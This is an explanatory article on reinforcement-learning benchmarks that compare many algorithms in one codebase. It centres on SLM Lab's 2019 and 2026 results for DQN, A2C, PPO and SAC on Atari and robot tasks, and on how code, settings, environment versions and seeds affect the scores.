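# Benchmarks that compare many reinforcement-learning algorithms in one codebase: design, cost and what they can establish

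## What a reinforcement-learning benchmark measures

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. A benchmark is a fixed set of simulated tasks, mostly video games and simulated robots, on which researchers train several algorithms and compare the rewards they collect. Researchers use these comparisons to choose an algorithm for their own work and to argue that a new algorithm improves on older ones. But an algorithm's score also depends on the code that implements it, the settings chosen beforehand, the exact version of the task, and chance. Benchmarks that train many algorithms with the same code are an attempt to control for these other factors.

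### How an agent learns from reward

Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as an exchange between an agent (the program that acts) and an environment (the simulated task). At every step the agent receives an observation, such as a screen image or a list of joint angles, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) turned this exchange into a common programming interface, and *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes its maintained successor. In both libraries, the "reset" command puts the environment in a starting state and "step" carries out one action. An algorithm that works with these two commands can train on any environment in the library that accepts the kind of action it produces.

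Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, uses a small example in which a taxi drives around a grid of 25 squares, picks up a passenger and delivers them to one of four places. The taxi can move in four directions, pick up or drop off. Each action costs one point, a delivery earns 20, and trying to pick up or drop off in the wrong place costs 10. One attempt, from the reset until the passenger gets out, is an episode. The sum of the rewards in an episode is the return:

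$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

A taxi that delivers its passenger in 13 actions, with no mistakes, has a return of 20 − 13 = 7. If it wanders and takes 60 actions, its return is 20 − 60 = −40.

The agent picks its actions according to a policy, usually written $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return. The taxi has only 500 possible states, so a table with 500 rows can hold everything the agent needs. A video game has too many possible screens to list in a table, so the algorithms in the benchmarks discussed here use neural networks and adjust their weights during training.

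Most of these algorithms also estimate how much reward lies ahead. The value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards counting for less:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that agents commonly train on the discounted sum of rewards, while researchers score them on the undiscounted sum. The agent must also explore, because if it always takes the action that looks best so far, it may never find a better one. A simple remedy is to take a random action occasionally.

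Hyperparameters are settings that the researcher chooses before training starts, such as the discount factor, the rate of random actions and the learning rate (how far each update moves the network's weights). A configuration is one complete set of these choices. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices, including the network's first weights, the exploratory actions and often the starting position of the task. A run is the training of one configuration on one environment with one seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end with quite different policies, because a lucky action early on changes the data the agent learns from later. Researchers therefore repeat the training with several seeds and average the results. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) addresses the statistical question of how many repeats they need.

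### Four algorithms that recur

DQN (deep Q-network) learns the values of actions. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) fed the last four screens of a game into a neural network with one output for each possible action. Each output estimates $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training moves this estimate towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward the agent has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Because the network needs an output for every action, DQN suits tasks with few possible actions.

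A2C, or advantage actor-critic, adjusts the policy directly. It has an actor, which gives the probability of each action, and a critic, which estimates the value of the current state. When an action brings more reward than the critic estimated, the update makes that action more likely, and the surplus is called the "advantage". *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced the parent algorithm, A3C. In A3C, several learners act in parallel copies of the environment and update shared weights at different times, whereas in A2C they update together.

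PPO, proximal policy optimisation, is also an actor-critic method. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to make several passes over each batch of experience without letting the policy lurch too far from where it started. They take the ratio $\rho$ between an action's probability under the new policy and under the old one, and maximise the average of

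$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\right)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once a good action has become 20% more likely than before, or a bad one 20% less likely, there is nothing to gain from pushing it further.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds a bonus for acting randomly, which keeps the agent exploring. It maximises the sum of $r + \alpha \mathcal{H}$, where $r$ is the reward, the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how random the choice of action is, and $\alpha$ weights the bonus. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018, *Soft Actor-Critic*) designed the algorithm for continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a joint. It learns from stored experience.

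### On-policy, off-policy and offline learning

A2C and PPO are on-policy algorithms, which means they learn only from data gathered by the current policy. After an update changes the policy, they discard the batch and collect a new one. DQN and SAC are off-policy algorithms, so they can store past steps in a large replay memory and keep learning from data that older versions of the policy produced. DQN can do this because the maximum in its training target refers to the best next action, whether or not the agent took it.

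Reusing old data takes extra computation. In the 2013 version of DQN, the agent takes one action, stores the result in a replay memory, and then updates the network on 32 stored steps drawn at random. Once the memory is full, each step is used about 32 times on average before newer data replace it. A2C uses each step once, and PPO uses it a handful of times. Mnih and colleagues cited the extra memory and computation per interaction as a reason to leave replay memory out of A3C. The original form of SAC needs further computation because each round of updates trains separate networks for the policy, state values and action values.

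Learning more from each step of experience makes sense on a physical robot, where every step takes real time. A simulator may produce thousands of steps a second, and then the updates are the slow part. Brockman and colleagues therefore distinguish an algorithm's final performance from its sample complexity, the amount of experience it needs to get there. They also warn that anyone can raise final performance by using more computation, which would make the benchmark a comparison of computing resources.

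Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define offline learning as learning from a fixed dataset, collected once by a policy that may be unknown. An off-policy agent still acts in the environment and adds to its stored data during training, whereas an offline agent does not act until training is over. This suits fields such as healthcare, where trial and error is dangerous. But if the network overrates an action that barely appears in the dataset, the agent cannot discover the error by trying it. Designers of an offline benchmark must therefore choose datasets as well as environments. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained policies on 114 datasets and included imitation learning, in which an algorithm copies the behaviour in the data.

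### Atari games and simulated robots

A suite is the set of environments on which a benchmark compares its algorithms. Two kinds turn up again and again.

The first consists of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, connected an emulator of the console to learning programs. The agent sees the screen, 160 pixels by 210, and chooses among at most 18 discrete actions, the joystick positions with and without the button pressed. The reward is usually the change in the game's score. The researchers chose the games because they are varied, interesting enough to represent problems an agent might meet in practice, and written by other people, so no researcher could shape the tasks to suit an algorithm. A high score doesn't always mean that the agent plays well. Machado and colleagues note that in some games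 an agent can accumulate points by circling through small rewards while ignoring what a human player would consider the goal.

Atari games themselves contain no randomness, so an agent could score well by memorising one long series of button presses. A common countermeasure is "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the official documentation for the Atari suite, the chance of this is 25% in v5 games and zero in v4 games. The default v5 games also repeat each chosen action for four frames, while the v4 games still in the standard list advance one frame at a time unless the user's code adds the repetition. The Foundation warns that sticky actions can lower an agent's performance. Two papers that report scores on Breakout may therefore have tested agents on somewhat different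 tasks.

The other common suite is named after MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Gymnasium has eleven MuJoCo environments, in which the agent makes a simulated body run, hop, stand up, balance or reach for a point. The observations are lists of numbers that describe the body's position and motion. The actions are continuous, since the agent sets how strongly to drive each joint. DQN in its ordinary form cannot handle continuous actions, so comparisons on robots tend to use PPO and SAC. Other suites, such as Roboschool, have much the same tasks but use a different simulator.

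These robot tasks have also changed between versions. In version 5, the Farama Foundation corrected several errors. One robot's right foot had less friction than its left. A bonus for staying in a "healthy" posture was given at every step, even when the posture was unhealthy, and a penalty for contact forces was always zero. Because of these fixes, the same policy can earn a different return on the old version and the new.

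The way an episode ends also affects what an agent learns. An episode may end because the robot falls over, which Towers and colleagues call termination, or because a time limit runs out, which they call truncation. After termination no more reward can follow, so the algorithm should count the future as worth zero, but after truncation the robot could have carried on, so the algorithm should use its estimate of the rewards still to come. They give the example of a car race over a set number of laps. If the finish is treated as termination, the agent may cross the line in a way that would wreck the car a moment later, because nothing after the finish affects its reward. If it is treated as truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race went on. The older Gym did not clearly separate the two, and a program that confuses them trains its agent on a slightly different problem.

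### Two papers and one comparison

Suppose that two papers, both invented, report results on the same walking robot. Paper A introduces algorithm X and paper B introduces algorithm Y.

| | Paper A, algorithm X | Paper B, algorithm Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 4,200 | 3,600 |
| Code | the group's own | a public library |
| Configurations tried | 200 | 1, the library's default |
| Environment version | v4 | v5 |
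| Training length | 3 million steps | 1 million steps |
| Seeds | 3 | 10 |

X may well lead by 600 points because it is the better algorithm, but there are many other possible explanations. Y's library may treat every time limit as a fall. Y might have scored 600 points higher with a better learning rate, which nobody looked for, or with two million more steps. If the old version of the environment gave one point per step that the new version does not, 600 steps would account for the whole gap. Chance alone could also explain it. Suppose the three runs of X scored 5,600, 4,900 and 2,100, an average of 4,200. If the first seed had scored the same as the third, the average would have been about 3,030, which is below Y's score.

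One can write the dependence down as

$$\text{score} = f(\text{algorithm, code, configuration, environment, training length, seed})$$

and the two papers differ in all six places. To learn about the first, someone has to train both algorithms again and control the other five. Keng, Graesser and Cvitkovic (2019), in *SLM Lab*, built a codebase for this purpose. Even there, "the same for everyone" is not always possible. PPO has a clipping limit and DQN has none; DQN has a replay memory and A2C has none. There is no such thing as giving all of them the same configuration, and equal numbers of steps mean unequal amounts of computation.

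### The choices a benchmark must make

Anyone comparing reinforcement-learning algorithms on a benchmark has to make at least six decisions. Machado and colleagues found that Atari papers differed on several of them, and *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) treats many of them as general problems of experimental method.

- Code. The algorithms can share their networks, data storage and training loop, or each can run in its authors' original program.
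- Environments. The designer picks the suite and also the version and its settings: whether actions stick, how many frames an action lasts, whether losing a life ends a training episode.
- Tuning. Someone must decide how many configurations to try for each algorithm (its tuning budget), and whether to look for one configuration that serves the whole suite or a separate one for every environment.
- Training length. A fixed number of episodes is a poor measure, because in many games a better player survives longer and so collects more data. Counting frames avoids this, as long as everyone counts the skipped ones: at four frames per action, 10 million decisions are 40 million frames.
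- Seeds. More runs per configuration give a steadier average and cost proportionally more.
- Aggregation. A game of Pong stops at 21 points, while scores in other games run into the thousands, so a plain average over games would mostly reflect the games with big numbers. Benchmarks often rescale each return first, for instance between a random policy and an expert (a normalised score), and then take a mean, a median or the mean of the middle half of the scores (the interquartile mean).

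These choices all draw on the same computing budget. Testing four algorithms on 50 environments, with 20 configurations per algorithm and five seeds per configuration, takes 4 × 50 × 20 × 5 = 20,000 runs, and Patterson and colleagues say a single task commonly uses the equivalent of 30 days of experience. A group without enough computing power for all of this has to drop environments, try fewer configurations, shorten the training or use fewer seeds.

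## How SLM Lab built a benchmark in one codebase

Keng and colleagues used their computing budget to cover many environments. In December 2019 they published scores for six algorithm variants on 77 environments, with four seeds per score. Every algorithm ran in the SLM Lab codebase. The developers rebuilt the software in 2026 and ran new comparisons.

### Algorithms as additions to one another

SLM Lab builds an agent out of three classes. The Algorithm class picks the actions, computes the loss and runs the training step. The Net class holds the neural networks. The Memory class stores the agent's experience and returns it in batches. DQN and PPO can therefore share the code that builds a network, while DQN uses a large replay memory and PPO uses a memory that keeps only the current batch.

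The algorithms also inherit code from one another, with each new class replacing only the parts that differ from its parent. SLM Lab's *Algorithm Families* shows two branches. One runs from SARSA, an older method of learning action values, to DQN and then double DQN. The other starts with REINFORCE, the simplest way of adjusting a policy directly. Actor-Critic adds a critic to REINFORCE, and PPO and SAC both extend Actor-Critic. According to SLM Lab's *Architecture*, PPO adds the clipped objective and training in small batches, while SAC adds the entropy bonus and a pair of Q-networks.

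Keng and colleagues use PPO as an example. It differs from Actor-Critic in its policy loss and training loop, and it needs a second copy of the actor. In SLM Lab, these changes require replacing five methods, with about 140 lines of code. They argue that if PPO and Actor-Critic score differently in SLM Lab, the cause must be in those 140 lines. Comparing two separate programs could not narrow the cause down that far, because the programs might also scale their observations differently or start from different network weights.

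This argument seems right about the code, but PPO and Actor-Critic also have settings, most of which are outside the 140 lines. In the 2026 Atari runs, A2C trains with a learning rate of 0.0007 and PPO with 0.00025, and they use different optimisers (the rule that turns a gradient into a change of weights). The gap between their scores therefore reflects both the 140 lines and these settings.

Inheritance also helps with debugging. Once A2C worked, Keng and colleagues found PPO and SAC straightforward to fix. But a mistake in the shared code affects every algorithm, so it can make nearly every score wrong without changing the ranking. During Atari training, SLM Lab replaces each reward with its sign, so a target worth 200 points counts as 1. The developers at first forgot to turn this off when they scored their agents, and the results looked much worse than they were in every game except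 Pong, where each point is already worth 1. They noticed only when they watched the trained agents play.

### Sessions, trials and experiments

SLM Lab organises training into three levels. A session is a single run with one seed. A trial is a set of sessions that differ only in their seeds. An experiment is a set of trials with different configurations, for example to find which learning rate suits PPO on a given task. Testing 16 learning rates with four seeds each takes 16 trials and 64 sessions.

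SLM Lab's *Core Concepts* describes one trial of PPO on CartPole, a small task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The program runs four sessions of 200,000 frames, each with its own seed, agent and environment. It then averages their results and plots the mean with its standard deviation. Every score in the benchmark tables comes from one such trial.

### The specification file

Each trial starts from a specification file, a text file that lists every setting. The file for PPO on Atari games, which Keng and colleagues print in full, contains choices like these:

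| Part of the file | What it sets | PPO on Atari, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| agent: algorithm | the algorithm and its coefficients | discount factor 0.99, clipping limit 0.1, four passes over each batch |
| agent: memory | how to store experience | current batch only |
| agent: net | network and optimiser | three convolutional layers, then 512 units; learning rate 0.00025, falling to zero |
| env | environment and training length | 16 copies of the game in parallel, 10 million frames |
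| meta | how to run the trial | four sessions |
| search | hyperparameter ranges to try | not used |

The saved file also records the code version, as an identifier from the version-control program Git. To repeat a run, a researcher fetches that version of SLM Lab and starts it with the saved file. Keng and colleagues wanted to stop important choices from being hidden in the code. They had made this mistake themselves while writing A2C, when they fixed the scaling of observations in some places but not in others and spent days debugging as a result.

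Because the file is public, anyone can check how similar the conditions were for two algorithms. Double DQN and PPO build their networks from the same Net class, but the double DQN file for the same Atari games specifies a final layer of 256 units instead of PPO's 512 and more filters in the last convolutional layer. It also sets a constant learning rate that is a tenth of PPO's starting value.

Repeating a run from its code version and settings file also depends on other people's software. According to SLM Lab's *CHANGELOG.md*, by 2026 the libraries used by the 2019 version no longer compiled on modern hardware, especially on machines with ARM processors such as Apple's. Someone who wants to repeat a 2019 run today may therefore need an old computer, even with the exact code and settings.

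### Six algorithm variants on 77 environments

The 77 environments are 62 Atari games, 11 simulated robots from Roboschool and four tasks built in the Unity game engine. The algorithms are DQN, DDQN+PER, PPO, SAC and two forms of A2C. DDQN+PER strengthens DQN with double DQN, which corrects DQN's tendency to overrate actions, and prioritised experience replay, which more often replays the steps the network predicted worst. The n-step form of A2C estimates the advantage by adding up a fixed number of rewards before relying on the critic, while the GAE (generalised advantage estimation) form blends estimates over many such lengths.

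Only A2C and PPO ran on all 77 tasks. The two DQN variants can't produce the continuous actions needed to control a robot's joints, so they ran on the Atari games and the two Unity tasks with discrete actions, 64 in total. SAC has scores on the robot tasks, the Unity tasks and four Atari games, 19 in total. All the algorithms also have scores on Lunar Lander, a small task not counted in the 77.

Keng and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, their benchmark was the largest comparison of algorithms in a single codebase. They may well have been right, but a reader cannot check the claim from the paper. It surveys more than twenty other libraries and notes whether each publishes benchmark results, without counting the environments those results cover.

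Agents trained for 10 million frames on Atari, not counting skipped frames, 2 million on the Unity tasks and most robots, and 50 or 100 million on the three humanoid robots. The program recorded a checkpoint every 10,000 frames on Atari and every 1,000 elsewhere. The score is the average over the last 100 checkpoints, then over the four seeds. On an Atari game, those checkpoints cover the last million frames, a tenth of the training, so a brief period of good play followed by a collapse adds little to the score.

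For tasks with discrete actions, the main results are these:

| Algorithm | Breakout | Pong | Qbert | Seaquest | Lunar Lander | Unity Hallway | Unity PushBlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 443 | 20.58 | 13,460 | 1,715 | 214 | 0.73 | 4.97 |
| A2C (n-step) | 398 | 19.56 | 13,590 | 1,684 | 68.23 | −0.96 | 4.93 |
| A2C (GAE) | 377 | 19.31 | 12,405 | 1,070 | 25.21 | 0.08 | 4.68 |
| DDQN+PER | 182 | 20.5 | 11,426 | 4,405 | 233 | 0.27 | 4.93 |
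| DQN | 80.88 | 18.48 | 5,494 | 1,185 | 192 | −0.32 | 4.88 |
| SAC | 3.51 | 19.87 | 923 | 171 | 276 | 0.01 | −0.70 |
| Random play | 1.26 | −20.4 | 157 | 106 | −162 | −0.99 | −1.00 |

PPO has the highest score on four of the seven environments, but two of those wins are too narrow to mean much. It beats DDQN+PER by 20.58 to 20.5 on Pong, where the maximum score is 21, and the result on PushBlock is just as close. On Breakout, by contrast, PPO scores more than five times as much as plain DQN. On Seaquest, DDQN+PER scores more than twice as much as every other algorithm, including PPO.

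The full Atari table, which leaves out SAC, shows similar results. PPO scores highest on 30 of the 62 games, one of the two A2C forms on 16, DDQN+PER on 15 and plain DQN on one. Some of these wins mean very little. A2C wins Elevator Action with 9,966 points, while random play earns 9,851. PPO wins Montezuma's Revenge with an average of 1.08 points, where the other four algorithms score between 0 and 0.19. On four games (Defender, Elevator Action, Skiing and Solaris), PPO scores below random play.

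### Reading the continuous-control table

The other main table covers the tasks with continuous actions: all 11 robots and two Unity tasks. SAC performs best here. The version below keeps only the better A2C score on each task and adds SAC's lead as a percentage of PPO's score.

| Task | A2C (better form) | PPO | SAC | SAC's lead over PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,396 | 1,843 | 2,915 | 58% |
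| Atlas, walking forward | 88 | 172 | 800 | 365% |
| HalfCheetah | 712 | 1,960 | 2,497 | 27% |
| Hopper | 710 | 2,042 | 2,045 | 0.1% |
| Inverted double pendulum | 4,410 | 8,076 | 8,085 | 0.1% |
| Inverted pendulum | 995 | 986 | 941 | −5% |
| Reacher | 12.9 | 19.51 | 19.99 | 2% |
| Walker2d | 280 | 1,660 | 1,894 | 14% |
| Humanoid | 99 | 2,388 | 2,621 | 10% |
| Humanoid, following a flag | 178 | 2,014 | 2,056 | 2% |
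| Humanoid, flag, harder | 253 | 680 | 280 | −59% |
| Unity 3DBall | 53.46 | 78.24 | 98.44 | 26% |
| Unity 3DBall, hard | 71.92 | 91.41 | 97.06 | 6% |

SAC has the highest score on 11 of the 13 tasks, but on one of those, Hopper, it leads PPO by only three points (2,045 to 2,042). Each score is an average over four runs, so PPO would have won if one of its runs had ended 13 points higher. The tables don't show how much the four runs differ (only the learning curves in the appendix do), but a later result gives a rough idea. In 2026 the developers trained PPO twice on a newer version of Hopper, with four seeds each time and a rewrite of the network code in between, and got averages of 1,972 and 1,654. Since PPO's average differed by 318 points between those two tests, a three-point lead is no evidence for either algorithm.

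The same goes for the inverted double pendulum, and probably for Reacher and the easier flag task, where SAC leads by 2%. On Walker2d, Humanoid and the hard version of 3DBall, the lead is between 6% and 14%, which could be real, but nobody can tell from an average of four runs without knowing their spread. Ant, Atlas and HalfCheetah are the best evidence for SAC, with 3DBall close behind. The harder flag task is equally good evidence for PPO, which scores more than twice as much as SAC there.

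The number of wins is itself some evidence that SAC is better than PPO. If the two were equally good and each task were an independent coin toss, SAC would win 11 or more of the 13 tasks only about 1% of the time. But the results aren't independent. Three of the tasks use a humanoid, two are pendulums and two are versions of the same ball game, so an algorithm that does well on one task will tend to do well on similar ones.

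The clearest result in the table is that A2C scores far below PPO and SAC. On Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and the two easier humanoid tasks, both PPO and SAC score more than twice as much as the better version of A2C, and on Humanoid they score more than twenty times as much. One or two bad seeds would not explain gaps that large. PPO's lead over A2C on these robots comes from the 140 lines of code combined with PPO's own settings.

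### Where the set-up departed from the original papers

Keng and colleagues report several places where they could not follow the papers that introduced the algorithms. Their DQN variants and SAC had a replay memory of 200,000 steps instead of 1 million, and the DQN variants also had a smaller final layer. On Breakout, Pong and Seaquest, SAC trained for 2 million frames, while the other algorithms trained for 10 million.

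These departures all affect the off-policy algorithms, because A2C and PPO have no replay memory to shrink. Keng and colleagues found that their A2C and PPO scores on Atari were comparable to those Schulman and colleagues had published. Their DQN scores were sometimes better and sometimes worse than the originals, and their SAC scores were typically worse. PPO's lead over DDQN+PER on Atari, 30 games to 15, may overstate its advantage, because DDQN+PER ran with a fifth of its usual memory. The robot results probably understate SAC's advantage, because SAC won 11 tasks even though Keng and colleagues suspect the small memory might have held it back.

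All published versions of SAC were for continuous actions, so Keng and colleagues wrote a new discrete version that samples its action from a set of probabilities. It did well on Pong and Lunar Lander, but they could not get it to train on the other Atari games. It scored 3.51 points on Breakout, where random play scores 1.26. They say SAC needs more computation than the other algorithms, which made extensive tuning impractical. We therefore can't tell from these results whether SAC itself is bad at Atari games or only this version with these settings.

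The 2026 results suggest that the version and its settings had a lot to do with it. By then the developers had replaced the sampling method with an exact calculation over all the actions, and SAC again trained for 2 million frames. On Qbert its score rose from 923 to 3,332 and on Seaquest from 171 to 1,565, although the newer games are harder. (On Pong it fell, from 19.87 to 10.89.)

### The rebuild of 2026

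Version 5.0 of SLM Lab replaced most of the software that its algorithms run on. It switched from OpenAI Gym to Gymnasium as its interface library and from the abandoned Roboschool to MuJoCo, and it removed Unity from the core package. It also moved the Atari games to their v5 versions, which have sticky actions. SLM Lab's *Public Benchmark Data* warns against comparing old and new scores directly, because reward scales and physics have changed.

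The developers also corrected how the algorithms handle termination and truncation, which the old Gym had reported with the same "done" signal. They write in SLM Lab's *Changelog* that the shared signal led to "subtle bugs and inconsistent behavior". The error probably affected the 2019 robot scores, since it does the most harm on tasks with a time limit. Every algorithm had the error, but it may not have affected them all equally.

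Version 5.1 changed how the software defines its networks, version 5.2 added an algorithm called CrossQ, and version 5.3 added 54 robot tasks from MuJoCo Playground, a collection that runs its physics on a graphics processor. CrossQ is a form of SAC that does without target networks, the slowly changing copies that usually supply the training targets. After these releases the coverage was as follows:

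| Suite | Environments | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Classic control (CartPole and similar) | 3 | REINFORCE, SARSA, DQN, DDQN+PER, A2C, PPO, SAC, CrossQ |
| Lunar Lander, discrete and continuous | 2 | DQN, DDQN+PER, A2C, PPO, SAC, CrossQ |
| MuJoCo robots | 11 | PPO, SAC, CrossQ |
| Atari games | 57 | A2C, PPO, SAC; CrossQ on 6 games |
| MuJoCo Playground | 54 | PPO |

That makes 127 environments, up from 77 in 2019, but only 73 of them have scores for more than one algorithm, whereas all 77 did in 2019. DQN and DDQN+PER, which had led on 16 Atari games, now have scores only on the smallest tasks, because the developers judged them too slow to run on Atari. In a planning note, the developers describe SLM Lab's PPO and SAC as sound in design but set to "2017-era defaults", so the new scores are for fairly plain versions of both.

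### MuJoCo: a different order

SLM Lab's *Continuous Benchmark* has results for PPO, SAC and CrossQ on 11 MuJoCo robots, from runs between January and March 2026. The table below also includes PPO's scores from before version 5.1 changed the network code, taken from *SLM-Lab Benchmarks*.

| Task | PPO, old network code | PPO | SAC | CrossQ | Million frames, PPO / SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,515 | 2,138 | 4,943 | 4,517 | 10 / 2 |
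| HalfCheetah | 5,852 | 6,241 | 9,815 | 8,617 | 10 / 4 |
| Hopper | 1,972 | 1,654 | 1,417 | 1,169 | 4 / 3 |
| Humanoid | 3,774 | 2,661 | 1,990 | 1,755 | 10 / 1 |
| Humanoid, standing up | 165,841 | 150,105 | 137,357 | 150,913 | 4 / 1 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 7,622 | 8,384 | 9,033 | 8,027 | 10 / 2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 945 | 950 | 928 | 878 | 4 / 2 |
| Pusher | −49.1 | −49.6 | −43.0 | −37.1 | 4 / 1 |
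| Reacher | −5.08 | −5.03 | −6.31 | −5.65 | 4 / 1 |
| Swimmer | 229 | 282 | 301 | 221 | 4 / 2 |
| Walker2d | 4,042 | 4,379 | 3,124 | 4,390 | 10 / 3 |

SAC now beats PPO on only five of the 11 tasks. Eight of the robots also appear in the 2019 table, in their Roboschool form. SAC beat PPO on seven of those eight in 2019 and on three in 2026.

This doesn't mean that SAC has got worse, because the two algorithms trained for the same number of frames on each robot in 2019, but in 2026 SAC had between a tenth and three-quarters as many as PPO. The developers gave SAC fewer because it takes longer on each frame, and they say that scores may still have been rising when training stopped. The scoring rule may add to the difference. It averages the last 100 checkpoints, which span a million frames at the stated interval of 10,000. On Humanoid, that is the last tenth of PPO's training but all of SAC's,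 so SAC's score would include its performance from the start of training. The simulator and the settings also changed, and the table doesn't show how much each of these causes contributed.

The two PPO columns can be used to check the code itself. According to the SLM Lab changelog, the results with the new network code "match or exceed original scores". For PPO, that is true on about two-thirds of these robots. The later score is about 15% lower on Ant and Hopper, 9% lower on the humanoid that stands up and 29% lower on Humanoid. The rewrite may have changed something that matters, or the four seeds may have scored lower by chance the second time. Either way, PPO's Humanoid score differs between the two versions of the codebase by more than the 671 points that separate PPO from SAC.

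### Atari: a smaller field

In SLM Lab's *Atari Benchmark*, PPO has the highest score on 47 of 57 games, A2C on eight and SAC on two. In the 2019 table, PPO led on 30 of 62 games. Much of the difference is because the later benchmark does not include the two DQN variants in the 2019 table. Without them, PPO would have led on 43 of the 62 games.

PPO also had an advantage in tuning, because the developers tried up to three settings of one of its hyperparameters (lambda) on each game and kept the best. SAC trained for 2 million frames while PPO and A2C trained for 10 million, which makes SAC's many losses hard to interpret. It still won on two games, Beam Rider and Frostbite. CrossQ did poorly on most of its six games. On Pong it scored −20.59, about the same as random play.

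The A2C and PPO scores also come from slightly different versions of the software. The A2C numbers are identical to those in the earlier set of results, and their data folders are dated 31 January and 1 February. The PPO runs date from mid-February and use the new network code. The difference is harmless if the new code didn't affect learning, but the Humanoid results leave some doubt about that. It doesn't matter where PPO wins by a wide margin, as on Boxing (92 points to 1.8). On Solaris, A2C's lead of 2,224 to 2,213 was already too small to support a conclusion.

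### MuJoCo Playground: one algorithm on 54 tasks

SLM Lab's *Playground Benchmark* reports results only for PPO, trained for 100 million frames on each of the 54 Playground tasks. These consist of 25 standard control problems, 19 walking or balancing tasks for models of real robots, and ten tasks in which a robot handles objects. Scores range from about −3 on a task of turning a cube to 11,082 on one where a robot arm opens a cabinet, and the final score is zero on four of the walking tasks. Because the results cover only one algorithm, they cannot help anyone choose between PPO and SAC.

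SLM Lab's Playground results do test the code, because Playground comes with reference scores from another implementation of PPO. SLM Lab's working log, *Phase 5.1 PPO* (2026), compares the two implementations task by task. SLM Lab's PPO matches the reference on several tasks, such as balancing the pole (968 against 950), but falls far short on others, such as the walking humanoid (47 against 500). During this work, the developers found that their code had been feeding some robots' agents observations that it should have kept separate, and that they had trained the humanoids with settings meant for a different group of tasks.

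A pass or fail in the log could also depend heavily on the scoring rule. On a cart-and-pole task with sparse rewards, where the reference score is 700, PPO scored 545 when averaged over all of training and 992 at the end of training. The developers chose the end-of-training score because the reference scores are measured that way too. They repeatedly changed the settings for individual tasks and recorded the best result so far. When they repeated some of the best runs and did not match them, they noted that the old bests "represent lucky runs".

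## Other comparisons of many algorithms

Other researchers had trained many algorithms under common conditions before Keng and colleagues did, on simulated robots in 2016 and on Atari games in 2018. Later groups did the same for teams of agents and for offline learning. Most of these comparisons have fewer environments than SLM Lab's 77, and each concentrates on one family of algorithms or tasks.

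### Designs from 2016 to 2022

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, wrote eight algorithms and 31 tasks for a library called rllab. Five of the tasks are basic, such as balancing a pole on a cart. In seven more, a simulated body has to move forward as fast as possible. Another 15 are versions of the basic tasks that hide the velocities, add noise and delays, or change the physics from one episode to the next. In the last four, a robot has to collect food or find its way through a maze while also learning to move.

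Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) kept the *Dopamine* codebase small, at 12 files and a little over 2,000 lines. It contains DQN and three algorithms that build on it. C51 estimates how likely different returns are, instead of only their average. IQN does the same by another method, and Rainbow combines C51's approach with prioritised replay and multi-step rewards. Castro and colleagues ran all four on 60 Atari games and published the trained networks and logs, so that others could compare new algorithms with these four without repeating the runs.

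In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2020) changed only the way the agent explores in Dopamine's version of Rainbow. This is stricter than SLM Lab's comparison of PPO and Actor-Critic, because the learning algorithm's settings also stay the same.

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) compares nine algorithms for teams of agents that all receive the same reward. Its code extends PyMARL, an existing library that had four of the nine. For offline learning, *CORL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2022) compares ten methods on 30 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection.

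CORL is one codebase in a looser sense than SLM Lab. Each algorithm has its own file of a few hundred lines, and the files repeat code instead of sharing modules. Tarasov and colleagues chose this layout because shared modules often hide small details that affect performance. A mistake in one file cannot spread to the others, but two files may handle the same step differently.

| Comparison | Year | Methods | Tasks | Seeds | How they chose the settings |
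|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | 2016 | 8 | 31 control tasks | 5 | grid search on two tasks per category; published settings for one algorithm |
| Castro and colleagues | 2018 | 4 | 60 Atari games | 5 | one uniform set for all four |
| Taïga and colleagues | 2020 | 6 ways of exploring | 60 Atari games | 5 | tuning on one game; two methods tuned again on five others |
| Papoudakis and colleagues | 2020 | 9 | 25 team tasks | 5 | grid search on one task per environment |
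| Tarasov and colleagues | 2022 | 10 | 30 datasets | 4 | mostly the original papers' settings; one algorithm retuned |

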